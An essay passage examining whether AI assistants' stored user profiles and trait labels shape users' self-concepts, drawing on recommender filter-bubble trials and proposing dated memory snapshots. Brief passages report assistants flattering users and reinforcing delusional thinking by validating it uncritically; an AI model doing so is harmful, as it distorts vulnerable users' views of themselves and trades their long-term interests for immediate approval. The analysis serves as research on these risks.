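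Other systems may be much faster. *Reglos* (2026) describes one that rewrites the user's profile every night from facts that are still current. But *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) concerns assistants whose answers remain out of date after the stored memory has changed, so researchers should measure $u$ from the answers as well as from the profile. The value of $u$ may also vary over time. In *RGMem* (2025), a profile changes only once enough evidence has built up, so the profile would stay at 30 for a while and then jump.

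To estimate $a$, researchers would have to vary the label at random and measure how far self-ratings move toward it. Psychologists already do this with feedback from other people. *Brain mediators of biased social learning of self-perception in social anxiety disorder* uses an equation of the same form as Maya's, in which self-esteem moves some fraction of the way toward each judge's feedback, with separate fractions for good and bad news. *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* compares how far people change their ratings of their own traits after desirable and undesirable feedback. *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* also treats people as selective about which feedback they accept. So $a$ probably has several values and may be smaller for an insulting label than for a flattering one.

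People whose assistant keeps no memory of them are the best source for estimating $c$, because no profile is influencing them. Researchers would need frequent self-ratings and an outside record of conduct, such as courses completed or friends' ratings. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024), in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, collected part of this data from 679 people who were trying to change their personality. For three months, participants rated their traits each week and reported how much they had practiced new behavior. But people who see themselves as more disciplined may also report more practice, so self-reports alone can't show whether behavior or self-image changed first.

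The hardest quantity to measure is how much people's behavior follows their self-concept. Researchers would have to change people's self-concepts at random, then track their behavior over the following months without letting the assistant act on the label. Otherwise Maya might take shorter courses only because the assistant keeps suggesting them.

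## What studies of recommender filter bubbles found

Recommender systems have run loops like these with billions of users for years. Researchers have audited what the systems show people and, in several large trials, changed people's feeds to see whether their attitudes changed.

The term *filter bubble* comes from the activist Eli Pariser, who argued in a 2011 book that personalization would surround people with more of what they already liked and believed. GroupLens' *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, a post from the research group behind the film site MovieLens, describes the fear as recommenders trapping people in increasingly similar content. The argument combines three claims:

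1. Recommenders narrow what people see.
2. Seeing a narrower range changes what people think or want.
3. The change builds up, because people who have changed make choices that narrow their recommendations further.

One of these claims can be false even if another is true. YouTube might show someone political videos from only one side without changing their opinions, or their opinions might change once and then stay the same.

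### What recommenders show people

In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) followed MovieLens users over time and measured how varied their films were, using the tags that users attach to films. The recommended films became slightly more alike. But users who watched recommended films narrowed their viewing less than users who didn't, and they rated their films higher. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so those who did were perhaps more open to variety to begin with.

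Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar give another explanation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. Their simulated users choose increasingly similar items even without a recommender. Recommendations widen each person's range but make different people's choices more alike, as in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. An assistant's users should therefore be compared with people whose choices narrow on their own, rather than with people who try everything. Without an assistant, Maya might never have looked beyond the evening classes she already knew, so one that suggests only short courses could still give her more choice than she had before.

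Early research on news also found only mild effects. One study of Google News found no strong evidence of a filter bubble, according to *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021). Bakshy, Messing and Adamic reported in 2015 that Facebook users' own choices did more than the feed's ranking to limit how much news they saw from the other political side. But they studied only people who stated their politics on their profile, a small minority of users.

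Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analyzed 2020 data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Some of the tilt toward like-minded sources would exist without any algorithm, since people tend to befriend people like themselves.

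Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which found that recommendations among 800 political channels favored mainstream and politically neutral content. Such audits can show what YouTube recommends, but not what people would have watched without the recommendations.

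Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to compare what people watched with what they would have watched by following YouTube's recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people and, for each person, had four bots watch the same 60 videos from that history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three picked theirs from YouTube's recommendations, for example by always playing the first video in the sidebar.

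The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat any viewing that current recommendations don't explain as the person's own preference. If YouTube had moved someone to the right in 2018, they would count that person's viewing in 2022 as preference, and the recommender would seem to be moderating it. YouTube also changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so these results can't rule out that the earlier version made people's viewing more partisan.

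In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, however long the history was. They lingered on the homepage, and lasted longer there after 120 far-right videos than after 30. In the model of Maya and her profile, the sidebar has a high $u$ and the homepage a lower one. A system's designers therefore partly decide how long it keeps an outdated picture of a user.

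### Trials that changed people's feeds

Testing Pariser's claim about people requires changing some people's feeds at random, because bots have no opinions to change. Academics did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

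Nyhan and colleagues kept Facebook's ranking but moved all content from like-minded sources lower in the feed. This content then made up 36.2% of the feed, compared with 53.7% in the control group. They found no effect on any of eight measures, including belief in false claims and *affective polarization*, which is hostility toward the other party and its supporters.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube. In three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. Some people got evenly balanced sets, while others got three videos from the side they had just watched and one from the other. The slanted sets affected which videos people chose but had little effect on their opinions.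 The few significant changes in policy views all came from one experiment, and the largest was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment gave some people increasingly extreme videos and also found no substantial effect.

Other trials have found changes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. Pushing these posts down for a week made people about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Showing another group more of them made that group about 2.5 degrees colder.

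In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's opinions on current issues, such as the war in Ukraine, more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on the opinions of people who were already using it.

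In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit simultaneously, from before the 2024 US election until after the inauguration. One, for example, favored posts that supporters of both parties would probably value, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization very slightly. They had no detectable effect on well-being.

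| Trial | People | Time with changed feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 per platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none when switched off |
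| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations |

### Why only some trials found an effect

The trials changed very different amounts of political content. On Facebook, about 6.9% of the median user's feed was political, and like-minded sources supplied 55% of the political content the median user saw. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by about a third, so they removed roughly

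$$0.069 \times 0.55 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the feed, or one post in 80. (They argue that posts about other subjects can also carry political signals, which is one reason they pushed down everything from these sources.) In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, the hostile and antidemocratic posts made up 10.6% of the feed, and the extension reduced people's exposure to them by 91%. That is nearly one post in ten.

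The treatment in the imitation of YouTube was weak too. Slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is between a quarter and a half of one extra like-minded video. A difference that small would change people's views on gun control only if those views were very fragile. However, which opening video moderates saw affected their views more than the slant of the recommendations did.

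The trials on X suggest that it also matters whether researchers switch an algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off, so the activists' posts would also appear in the chronological feed. This could explain why the trial by Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, since its participants had already been using Meta's algorithms. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a quarter of the X users had been using the chronological feed before the trial, and they may react to an algorithm differently from people who were happy with the default.

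A trial of memory could fail in the same way. If Maya's profile has already led her to give up on long courses, turning memory off won't make her reconsider them. Researchers who turned memory off for existing users might therefore find no effect, even if it had changed them considerably. They would do better to recruit people who have never used an assistant with memory.

Some trials may also have been too imprecise to detect small effects. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook trial could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the effect that Stray and colleagues found was only a quarter of that size. Theirs was also one of ten outcomes they had planned to test, which makes chance a more plausible explanation than if they had tested only one. The teacher studies suggested that a label might have an effect of around 0.1 when someone acts on it, which the Facebook trial could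 also have missed.

Some attitudes may be easier to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's opinions about current issues but not in which party they identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. Peripheral beliefs in a person's self-concept are probably also easier to change than core ones.

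### Whether the effects build up

The claim that the changes build up has less support. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real YouTube viewers for many months and found that, on average, they didn't watch more radical content over time. Liu and colleagues analyzed transcripts of YouTube videos and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

The results of trials on live feeds also fit a loop with an anchor, like the model of the news reader, in which opinions move to a new level and stop there. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of about 2 degrees after a week. If each week added as much again, the effect would reach 40 degrees after 20 weeks. Stray and colleagues changed feeds for about that long, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward the two parties shrank by only 1.5 degrees. The two trials used different rankings and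 measured slightly different outcomes, so this isn't a clean comparison. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a settled effect, because people seem to adjust to changes in a platform over about three months.

These trials can't rule out changes that take years, or large changes in a few people. If a feed moved 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for any of these trials to detect. The trials also changed feeds for only a few thousand people at a time. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people influence each other and creators would adapt what they post. This limitation matters less for an assistant, since Maya's profile directly affects only her.

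The trials could also have missed entrenchment, in which a one-sided feed stops people from changing their minds. With a more varied feed, some people might move left and others right without changing the average. Researchers could detect this by testing whether people's answers before the trial predict their later answers less well in the group with the varied feed. The Facebook trial's data would probably allow this test.

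### People who see themselves in the feed

Political attitudes are different from self-concepts, and there is much less research on recommenders and identity, most of it based on interviews. For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students in California about TikTok's "For You" page, a stream of videos that TikTok selects for each user. Most believed that the algorithm had worked out who they were from what they watched. One said that "the algorithm is just you", or is at least trying to be.

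The students liked a feed that reflected many sides of them and kept up as they changed, which is why Lee and colleagues compare it to a crystal with many facets. The students disliked it when the feed was out of date. One student's Instagram recommendations were still full of Disney posts from a phase she went through at 16. She was sick of them and used that page less and less.

Here, an old profile didn't entrench anything. But the student could easily tell that she no longer liked Disney, and she had TikTok to turn to. It is harder for Maya to tell whether she still struggles to finish things. A few other students were in a position more like Maya's. They thought the feed reflected them accurately and felt uncomfortable about some of the interests it showed, such as snack foods they considered unhealthy.

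Some students deliberately trained the feed. One noticed it showed her mostly white people, so she began liking videos by Black creators. Lee and colleagues suggest that users may do this to make the feed reflect who they want to be. An assistant's users could edit their profiles for the same reason, so a profile might sometimes help someone change.

*Why's Everyone on TikTok Now?* (Bhandari and Bimo, 2022) combines 14 interviews with a close examination of the app. Bhandari and Bimo argue that TikTok encourages an "algorithmized self". On older social networks, people developed an identity largely through contact with friends and followers, whereas on TikTok they mostly deal with a feed that keeps showing them aspects of themselves. An AI assistant goes further than TikTok in this respect, since its user may not be dealing with other people at all.

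An article in The Conversation reports that teenagers treat their recommendations as a largely accurate test of their self-image, but say they can easily ignore the feed when it doesn't match how they see themselves. If so, they behave much as self-verification theory predicts. The feed could still entrench what they already think if they believe it only when it matches.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what people believe about a feed and how it makes them feel, but they can't show whether the feed has changed anyone. A student who says that TikTok knows her may, like Forer's students, be agreeing with a picture that would fit almost anyone. People who say they ignore the feed could also be mistaken. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants, including those whose feeds hadn't changed, reported that the extension made no difference to their experience. Yet changing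 the feeds changed how people felt, on average, about the other party.

A trial of this kind could fairly easily include a better test. Stray and colleagues placed a survey question in people's feeds every week. If some had asked people to rate their own traits, the trial could also have measured whether a feed changes self-concepts over several months. The same method would be harder to use with ChatGPT, because a browser extension can't remove the profile, which enters the model's context on OpenAI's servers.

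### How far the comparison with assistants holds

The trials are a good reason to doubt that memory transforms most users' self-concepts within a few months. Any smaller effect is hard to estimate from them, because some differences between assistants and recommenders should make it larger and others should make it smaller.

A recommender can choose only from what other people have made, but an assistant writes each answer for one user, so a trait label can influence advice about almost anything she asks. This should make an assistant's effect on her self-concept larger than a recommender's. The effect should also be larger because advice on a question such as whether Maya should attempt a nine-month certificate depends on what she is like, whereas a video about the minimum wage isn't about the person watching it.

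An assistant can also describe its user in words, while users of a feed have to infer what it implies about them, as people did with targeted ads. If self-verification theory is right, stating a label should strengthen its effect when it fits the user's self-concept and weaken it when it doesn't. The recommender trials are more informative about labels that an assistant acts on without stating, which work more like a feed.

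The trials focused on political attitudes, which are hard to change because parties, news and friends constantly reinforce them. Self-concepts have support from people's own conduct and from those who know them well. Some beliefs about oneself are surely easier to change than party loyalty and others harder, so the trials could either understate or overstate how much an assistant's memory would affect self-concepts.

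Assistants probably have less influence than feeds through volume alone. Participants in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and few people ask an assistant that many questions, let alone that many about the same trait. Feeds also show people others like themselves, which can turn a personal trait into membership of a group. One student whom Lee and colleagues interviewed was Mexican and had found it hard to learn Spanish. TikTok showed her many people in the same position, who called themselves "no sabo" kids, and she enjoyed seeing them come together. An assistant usually offers only its own opinion, which should also make its effect smaller.

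The most important difference for entrenchment may be that a recommender mainly records what people do, such as which videos they watch to the end, while an assistant relies heavily on what they tell it. If Maya started finishing hour-long lectures, YouTube would have a record of it the same day. ChatGPT would have no record that she had finished a course unless she mentioned it or the information reached it some other way. Its profile of her could therefore stay out of date for longer, which should make entrenchment more likely than with a feed.

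## When a changed self-concept would be a harm

Suppose that an assistant's memory does change how Maya sees herself, or stops her view from changing. She isn't necessarily worse off. She may be right to conclude that she doesn't finish things, and may choose better courses because of it. The argument that memory harms her needs four premises:

1. People have an interest in forming their own view of who they are.
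2. A profile reduces them to a few categories.
3. Repeated use presents those categories as who they really are.
4. This narrows what they try to become.

### What each premise needs

Live Science's *AI can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation* gives a strong version of the first premise, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre and other existentialists. On this view, people have no fixed essence but continually create themselves, within limits such as where they were born, and they have a moral duty to do so freely. Few people would accept such a demanding duty, but a much weaker premise is enough for the argument. Maya's view of herself affects which courses she attempts, and she pays the fees and lives with the result, so she has a good claim to weigh the evidence herself.

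Even this modest premise supports two complaints. Memory might leave Maya with a less accurate or less useful view of herself, which is a harm in the ordinary sense. Or it might improve her view without giving her any chance to consider the change, which is more like a doctor choosing the right treatment without asking the patient.

On the second premise, Battaglia and Grossklags argue in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development* that profiling turns people's implicit claims about their identity into explicit declarations. Maya mentioned two courses and never declared herself a quitter, but her profile now contains something close to that declaration. Still, every description leaves out most of a person, as when a friend calls Maya "the funny one". Reducing a person this way becomes a problem only when someone treats the description as complete.

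People may also reduce themselves. In a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and Jean-Paul Peronard propose that people who often talk to sociable machines gradually adjust to what the machines can handle. They might become clearer, more consistent and more predictable, according to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026). If Maya got better help whenever she presented herself as someone with a follow-through problem, she might start to describe herself that way by habit. The researchers call the result "reduced personhood", and one could derive from it a right not to be reduced, meaning a right to remain more varied and less consistent than a system can easily handle. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says the researchers "found" this effect, but the paper is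 theoretical. It also concerns social robots and chatbots in general, not stored profiles.

The same paper has a useful argument for the third premise. Other people give us "heterogeneous and contestable evidence" about ourselves, the researchers write, while feedback from algorithms is "engineered to converge". A little statistics shows why this matters. If $n$ opinions of Maya all correlate with one another at $\rho$, together they are worth about

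$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. Five friends whose opinions correlate at 0.3 are worth about 2.3. Fifty remarks that an assistant bases on the same stored sentence have a correlation of 1, so they are worth one, though Maya may feel that she has heard it fifty times.

The family doctor Grant Blashki describes a mild version of this experience in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026). ChatGPT summed up his year from 909 conversations, picked out three recurring themes, and drew a still life of his possessions that included a stethoscope and a hang drum. He found the portrait accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it "without question", as if it were a considered verdict.

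The fourth premise is the one that most needs evidence, and so far it mainly has a model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose values have to keep up with a changing society while an assistant pulls them toward its record of what they used to value. If society changes at a steady speed $v$, a person's values trail behind it by

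$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $w$ is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings, $\alpha$ how strongly the assistant pulls, and $\lambda$ how quickly its record updates. The default settings put $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. The bracket has the same form as the one in the earlier model of Maya and her profile, where the delay also depended on the ratio of pull to updating.

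In this model, the mismatch between a person's values and the assistant's record settles at $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. So someone the assistant strongly holds back sees no more disagreement with it than someone it barely affects, and has no more reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, in which the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind the world.

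They also connect the result to the work of two philosophers. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. Maya can't fully know beforehand what kind of student nine months of accounting would make her, and if the assistant steers her away from it, she won't find out. Richard Pettigrew argues that when someone's values change over time, a rational choice should give weight to their past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives the future self no weight.

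However, the model concerns values rather than self-concepts, and it uses no human data. The trials of social media feeds also suggest that any narrowing would be small for most people over a few months. The four premises therefore describe a harm that is possible and might be serious for some people, but is not known to be common.

### Friends, diaries and unwelcome truths

Other people constantly shape our self-concepts, and we are often glad of it. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Drigotas and colleagues described the *Michelangelo phenomenon*, named after the sculptor's idea of releasing a figure from the stone. People whose partners saw them as the person they wanted to be, and treated them accordingly, tended to move closer to that ideal. An interest in forming one's own self-concept therefore can't be an interest in freedom from influence, because a good marriage would then violate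 it.

An assistant might do something similar. *AI-Mediated Self* describes "design for the self", a strand of design research that aims to make products that help people become who they want to be. Dash and colleagues found that desires were by far the most common psychological content in ChatGPT's saved memories, so those memories had some of the necessary material. An assistant that stored "wants to qualify as an accountant" and took it seriously could be good for Maya. But the partners in the Michelangelo research helped because they affirmed the *person's own* ideal, which a memory like "struggles to finish what she starts" does not do.

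A diary is a weaker comparison because it doesn't recommend courses to Maya and, even if it is full of harsh remarks about her, she wrote them herself.

Another objection is that accurate feedback can correct self-deception. If Maya overrates her persistence, leaving her alone could harm her, because she may pay for a course she will drop. Blashki sees clinical promise in such feedback, and imagines an assistant pointing out that someone's questions have shifted toward stress and sleep over three months and asking whether they are all right. A friend who noticed the same shift but said nothing, out of respect for the person's autonomy, would hardly deserve praise.

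This seems right, and it rules out any blanket objection to memory that changes how people see themselves. But more accurate feedback may not always be better for them. Fitness and mood trackers were also supposed to show people their true selves. *AI-Mediated Self* reports that, in studies, they often produced anxiety and self-criticism instead of straightforward improvement.

Many users also like being known. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), a defense of personalization by the think tank ITIF, attributes the appeal of assistants to continuity, since people dislike entering the same information repeatedly. ITIF offers this as an argument rather than survey data, but it seems plausible. Its examples are dietary preferences, writing styles, travel habits, accessibility needs and recurring work tasks. None is a trait label, so an assistant could provide nearly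 all of this convenience without storing anything about its users' characters.

Some users want recognition as well as convenience. The students who liked a TikTok feed that reflected their many sides wanted this from the feed, and someone who confides in an assistant may want it too. Removing every trait label would be a loss for these users.

### Four labels

These arguments pull in different directions, so it helps to try them on particular cases.

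**An accurate label that Maya endorses.** Maya reads that she struggles to finish things and agrees. The label may help her if the assistant responds by breaking a long course into stages. She can agree that it describes her now without accepting it as a forecast. "I don't finish things, and I want to change that" is a reason to plan the nine-month certificate carefully. If the assistant leaves out the certificate because of the label, it uses her honesty against her. Her agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, as Forer's students showed, and she might not have agreed before she read the line.

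**An accurate label that she rejects** is the hardest case, because she has an interest in deciding for herself, but correcting self-deception also has value. It becomes easier if she knows that she drops courses but doesn't want the label used in advice. That should nearly always be her decision, since she lives with the results. If instead she denies that the label is true, the assistant could reasonably mention the two courses once, when it matters, and let her answer. That would be better than dropping the subject and quietly continuing to recommend tasters.

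Suppose Maya's profile wrongly calls her highly disciplined. She enjoys this, and she would probably give the assistant's answers good ratings. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who train models on immediate satisfaction will reward such responses, while any harm appears later and elsewhere. Say the certificate costs $2,000 and is worth $4,000 to her if she completes it. If the label leads her to believe she has an 80% chance of completing it when her real chance is 40%, she expects to gain $1,200 but on average loses $400.

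A false label that is unflattering could cost her more. If her real chance is 80% and she believes it is 40%, she doesn't enroll and gives up an expected $1,200. Because she never tries, she also doesn't learn that the label is wrong. Experience can correct a flattering label more easily, and a flattering label may become partly true because she believes it, as high expectations sometimes do in schools. This is a reason to worry more about false criticism, although users are much less likely to complain about false praise.

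**A label that was true last year.** Maya has since finished three courses. The label was accurate when the assistant stored it, she may have approved it then, and she might still agree with it from habit. But it now misdescribes her and could make her slower to notice that she has changed. This is the clearest case of harm among the four, since neither self-deception nor her wish to be known is a reason to keep treating the label as current.

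Tomašev and colleagues assume that society is moving in a good direction, but acknowledge that an anchor to past values could protect people when it isn't. A record of someone's earlier self-concept may offer similar protection. If Maya has a terrible month and decides that she has always been useless, an older profile that describes her as reliable might be kinder and more accurate than her present opinion of herself.

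### Criteria for judging a design

The cases suggest asking whether a memory system's labels are accurate and current, whether users know about them and can contest them, and whether they leave users room to change.

*Accuracy* has to mean that the label is true of the person. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, propose judging personalization by "narrative accuracy", roughly how well a system's picture of someone fits the story they tell about themselves. This respects people's authority over their own lives, but the flattering label could pass that test and the accurate one that Maya rejects would fail it. The standard would also favor entrenchment, because the profile that matched what she already believed about herself would fit best. Evidence about what she has done is a better test of a trait label, though narrative accuracy is better for judging what the assistant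 should count as important to her.

*Currency* needs its own test, because a system can record everything correctly and still be a year out of date. The test should measure the time between a real change in Maya and a change in the answers she gets. But the system shouldn't automatically give the most weight to the newest information, or one bad evening would outweigh three finished courses.

*Awareness* means that Maya can find out which labels are affecting the answers she gets. *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* (Delacroix and Veale, 2019) notes that an opaque system is harder to contest. But a notice under every answer could strengthen the label it discloses, as the experiments with targeted ads suggest. Letting her check the labels whenever she likes may be better than telling her every time.

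The chance to contest a label matters because it lets people correct mistakes, and arguably also in itself. Denton and colleagues report that people who work with AI on writing or other projects can keep a sense of ownership if they control the core ideas. The same may be true of a profile that Maya helps to write. But the chance to contest a label does little about false praise, because she has no wish to dispute it.

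A design could meet the other four criteria and still fail *room to change*. A label can be true, up to date, visible and undisputed, and the assistant can still treat it as settling what Maya should attempt. WACC's *Temporal selves under siege* argues for privacy as a "right to becoming", reasoning that control over raw data gives people little protection from what algorithms infer from it. Researchers could test for room to change by checking whether an assistant stops suggesting the more ambitious options when it has the label. If it still suggests the certificate, with a plan for the difficult months, the label has informed the advice without ruling out the option.

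### Adolescents and people in distress

The criteria should matter most for people whose view of themselves is least settled, since they have less basis for rejecting a label. Toral-Manson told Nautilus that people who are lonely, unwell, very young or having a hard time are the most vulnerable. That judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't come from a study.

Denton and colleagues see both benefits and risks for adolescents. Exploring an identity and talking about oneself are important parts of growing up, and a chatbot lets teenagers do both with less fear of ridicule. They also cite research suggesting that teenagers who confide only in chatbots could lose some of their sense of meaning and connection. It is unclear which causes which, because teenagers who already feel that life is meaningless may be more likely to avoid people. Other work, such as *Crafting the 'I'* (Looti and Abd-alazim,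 2026), approaches the subject through ethics and ontology. None of this work tests whether a stored trait label affects a 15-year-old more than a 40-year-old.

The evidence about people in distress is similarly indirect. Denton and colleagues cite reports that assistants have reinforced delusional thinking by validating it uncritically, which badly distorted some users' views of themselves. The cause in those reports is the assistant's agreement, and memory could make the harm worse only if it carried the delusion into new conversations. A more ordinary risk is that someone confides in an assistant mostly while depressed, and its profile still describes them that way after they have recovered.

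Stricter rules for these groups would be sensible, but an assistant would first have to identify their members. Unless users say that they are 15 or unwell, it can only infer this from their chats. "Emotionally fragile" is itself a trait label, and it may be wrong or may stay in the profile after the bad month that prompted it. Leaving such labels out of all profiles unless users ask for them would avoid that problem, though some users would have liked the assistant to notice that they were struggling.

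## Storing memories as dated snapshots

A label that was true of Maya last year can hold her back this year. An assistant could reduce that risk by storing what she said and when she said it, without judging her character. This kind of entry is a *dated snapshot*, an observation stored with its date and source.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes a similar distinction in human memory. *Episodic memory* holds particular events, such as a conversation last Tuesday, while *semantic memory* holds general knowledge that has lost its context. "Struggles to finish what she starts" is a semantic memory, and a snapshot would keep the event that led to it.

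### Maya's entry, rewritten

A system that stored snapshots would do five things:

1. Record the observation, in Maya's own words where possible, and leave out the trait.
2. Attach the date, the source and the context. The date she mentioned something needs a separate field from the date it happened, since a remark in March may concern a course from years ago.
3. Set a review date, after which the entry stops entering new chats unless something has confirmed it.
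4. Keep later counter-evidence beside it.
5. Show the model all of this when it answers. A date in a database does nothing if the model never receives it.

Maya's entry might then look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | "I've already dropped two courses" |
| Mentioned | March 12, 2026 |
| Happened | Not stated |
| Context | Asked for help planning her evenings; gave no reason for dropping them |
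| Review | September 2026 |
| Later evidence | August 20, 2026: mentioned passing a ten-week bookkeeping course |

Suppose in December she asks, "Should I enroll in another course?" With only the old label in its context, the assistant might well recommend a two-week taster. The snapshot shows that she dropped two courses and finished one, which is too little evidence to label her. A good answer would discuss the accounting certificate on its merits and ask what got in the way the first two times. If she replies that her shifts kept changing, the assistant can suggest a course with recorded lectures, which it had no reason to do from the label alone.

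Some developers have built nearly the opposite. The instructions in *MemBuilder* (2026) tell a model to save personality traits and to extract more than the user explicitly states. One of its examples of a good entry begins "Personality: Introverted, analytical", with no date. *PersonaVLM* (2026) keeps a running score from 1 to 5 on each of five broad personality traits. After each turn, the model estimates the user's traits again and mixes the new estimate into the score, with a weight of about 0.5 at first, falling to 0.1 by the fiftieth turn. Even at that weight, seven gloomy messages in a row on one evening would move the score about halfway to the gloomy estimate, since $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$. The score would not record that the change came from a single evening.

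### Nouns, verbs and former selves

The design relies partly on the idea that the wording used to describe a trait affects how permanent it seems. For *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, Gelman and Heyman (1999) told 115 children aged five and seven about invented people, such as a girl called Rose who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children heard that Rose "is a carrot-eater", and half heard that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Those who heard the noun thought her habit would be more stable over time and across situations.

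This is a good reason to keep "quitter" out of a profile, but a weaker reason to prefer snapshots, because both of Gelman and Heyman's phrases were generalizations. "Struggles to finish what she starts" already uses a verb phrase instead of a noun, and the experiment didn't test whether a specific event, such as "dropped two courses", would seem even less permanent. The children were also judging strangers rather than themselves.

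The best-known evidence that nouns affect adults comes from elections, and it is disputed. Shortly before an election, Bryan and colleagues (2011) asked people about either "being a voter" or "voting". In New Jersey, about 90% of those who read the noun went on to vote, compared with 79% of those who read the verb. Gerber and colleagues (2016) tried the same wording on thousands of people before primary elections and found no effect. Bryan's team replied that primaries were the wrong setting because people care less about them, and the two sides later argued about a second replication. An 11-point rise in turnout from changing one word would be remarkable, so the null result from the larger study seems more believable. These studies also measured whether people voted, not whether they came to see themselves as voters.

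Research on how people view their past is more encouraging. Wilson and Ross (2001) found that people tend to criticize their former selves, especially distant ones, in ways that make their present selves look better. In one of their studies, students believed they had improved over a period when their self-ratings hadn't risen. If the memory had a date, Maya could therefore read "dropped two courses" as a fact about her former self.

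Dating memories has two drawbacks. First, if people see improvement that hasn't happened, a dated entry may make it too easy for Maya to dismiss a problem she still has. Second, dates may be least useful to people with low self-esteem, who are hurt most by unflattering labels. In later work, Ross and Wilson found that people with high self-esteem felt further from their past failures than from equally old successes, while people with low self-esteem didn't.

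### What ChatGPT does when time passes

ChatGPT's 2026 memory already does something similar for plans. OpenAI says that once a planned trip to Singapore is over, the memory changes to record that the user has been there, and when. OpenAI tests this with prompts whose right answer changes over time. In one example, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for takeout that is still open, and an assistant with a stale memory lists restaurants in Singapore. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the success rate on this "stay current" test rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 one.

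OpenAI's published examples cover facts, plans and preferences, and it doesn't seem to have published a similar test for traits. Traits are harder to keep up to date because, unlike a trip, Maya's habit of dropping courses had no scheduled end. The old entry's age is a reason to doubt it, but only evidence of what she has done since can show whether it still holds.

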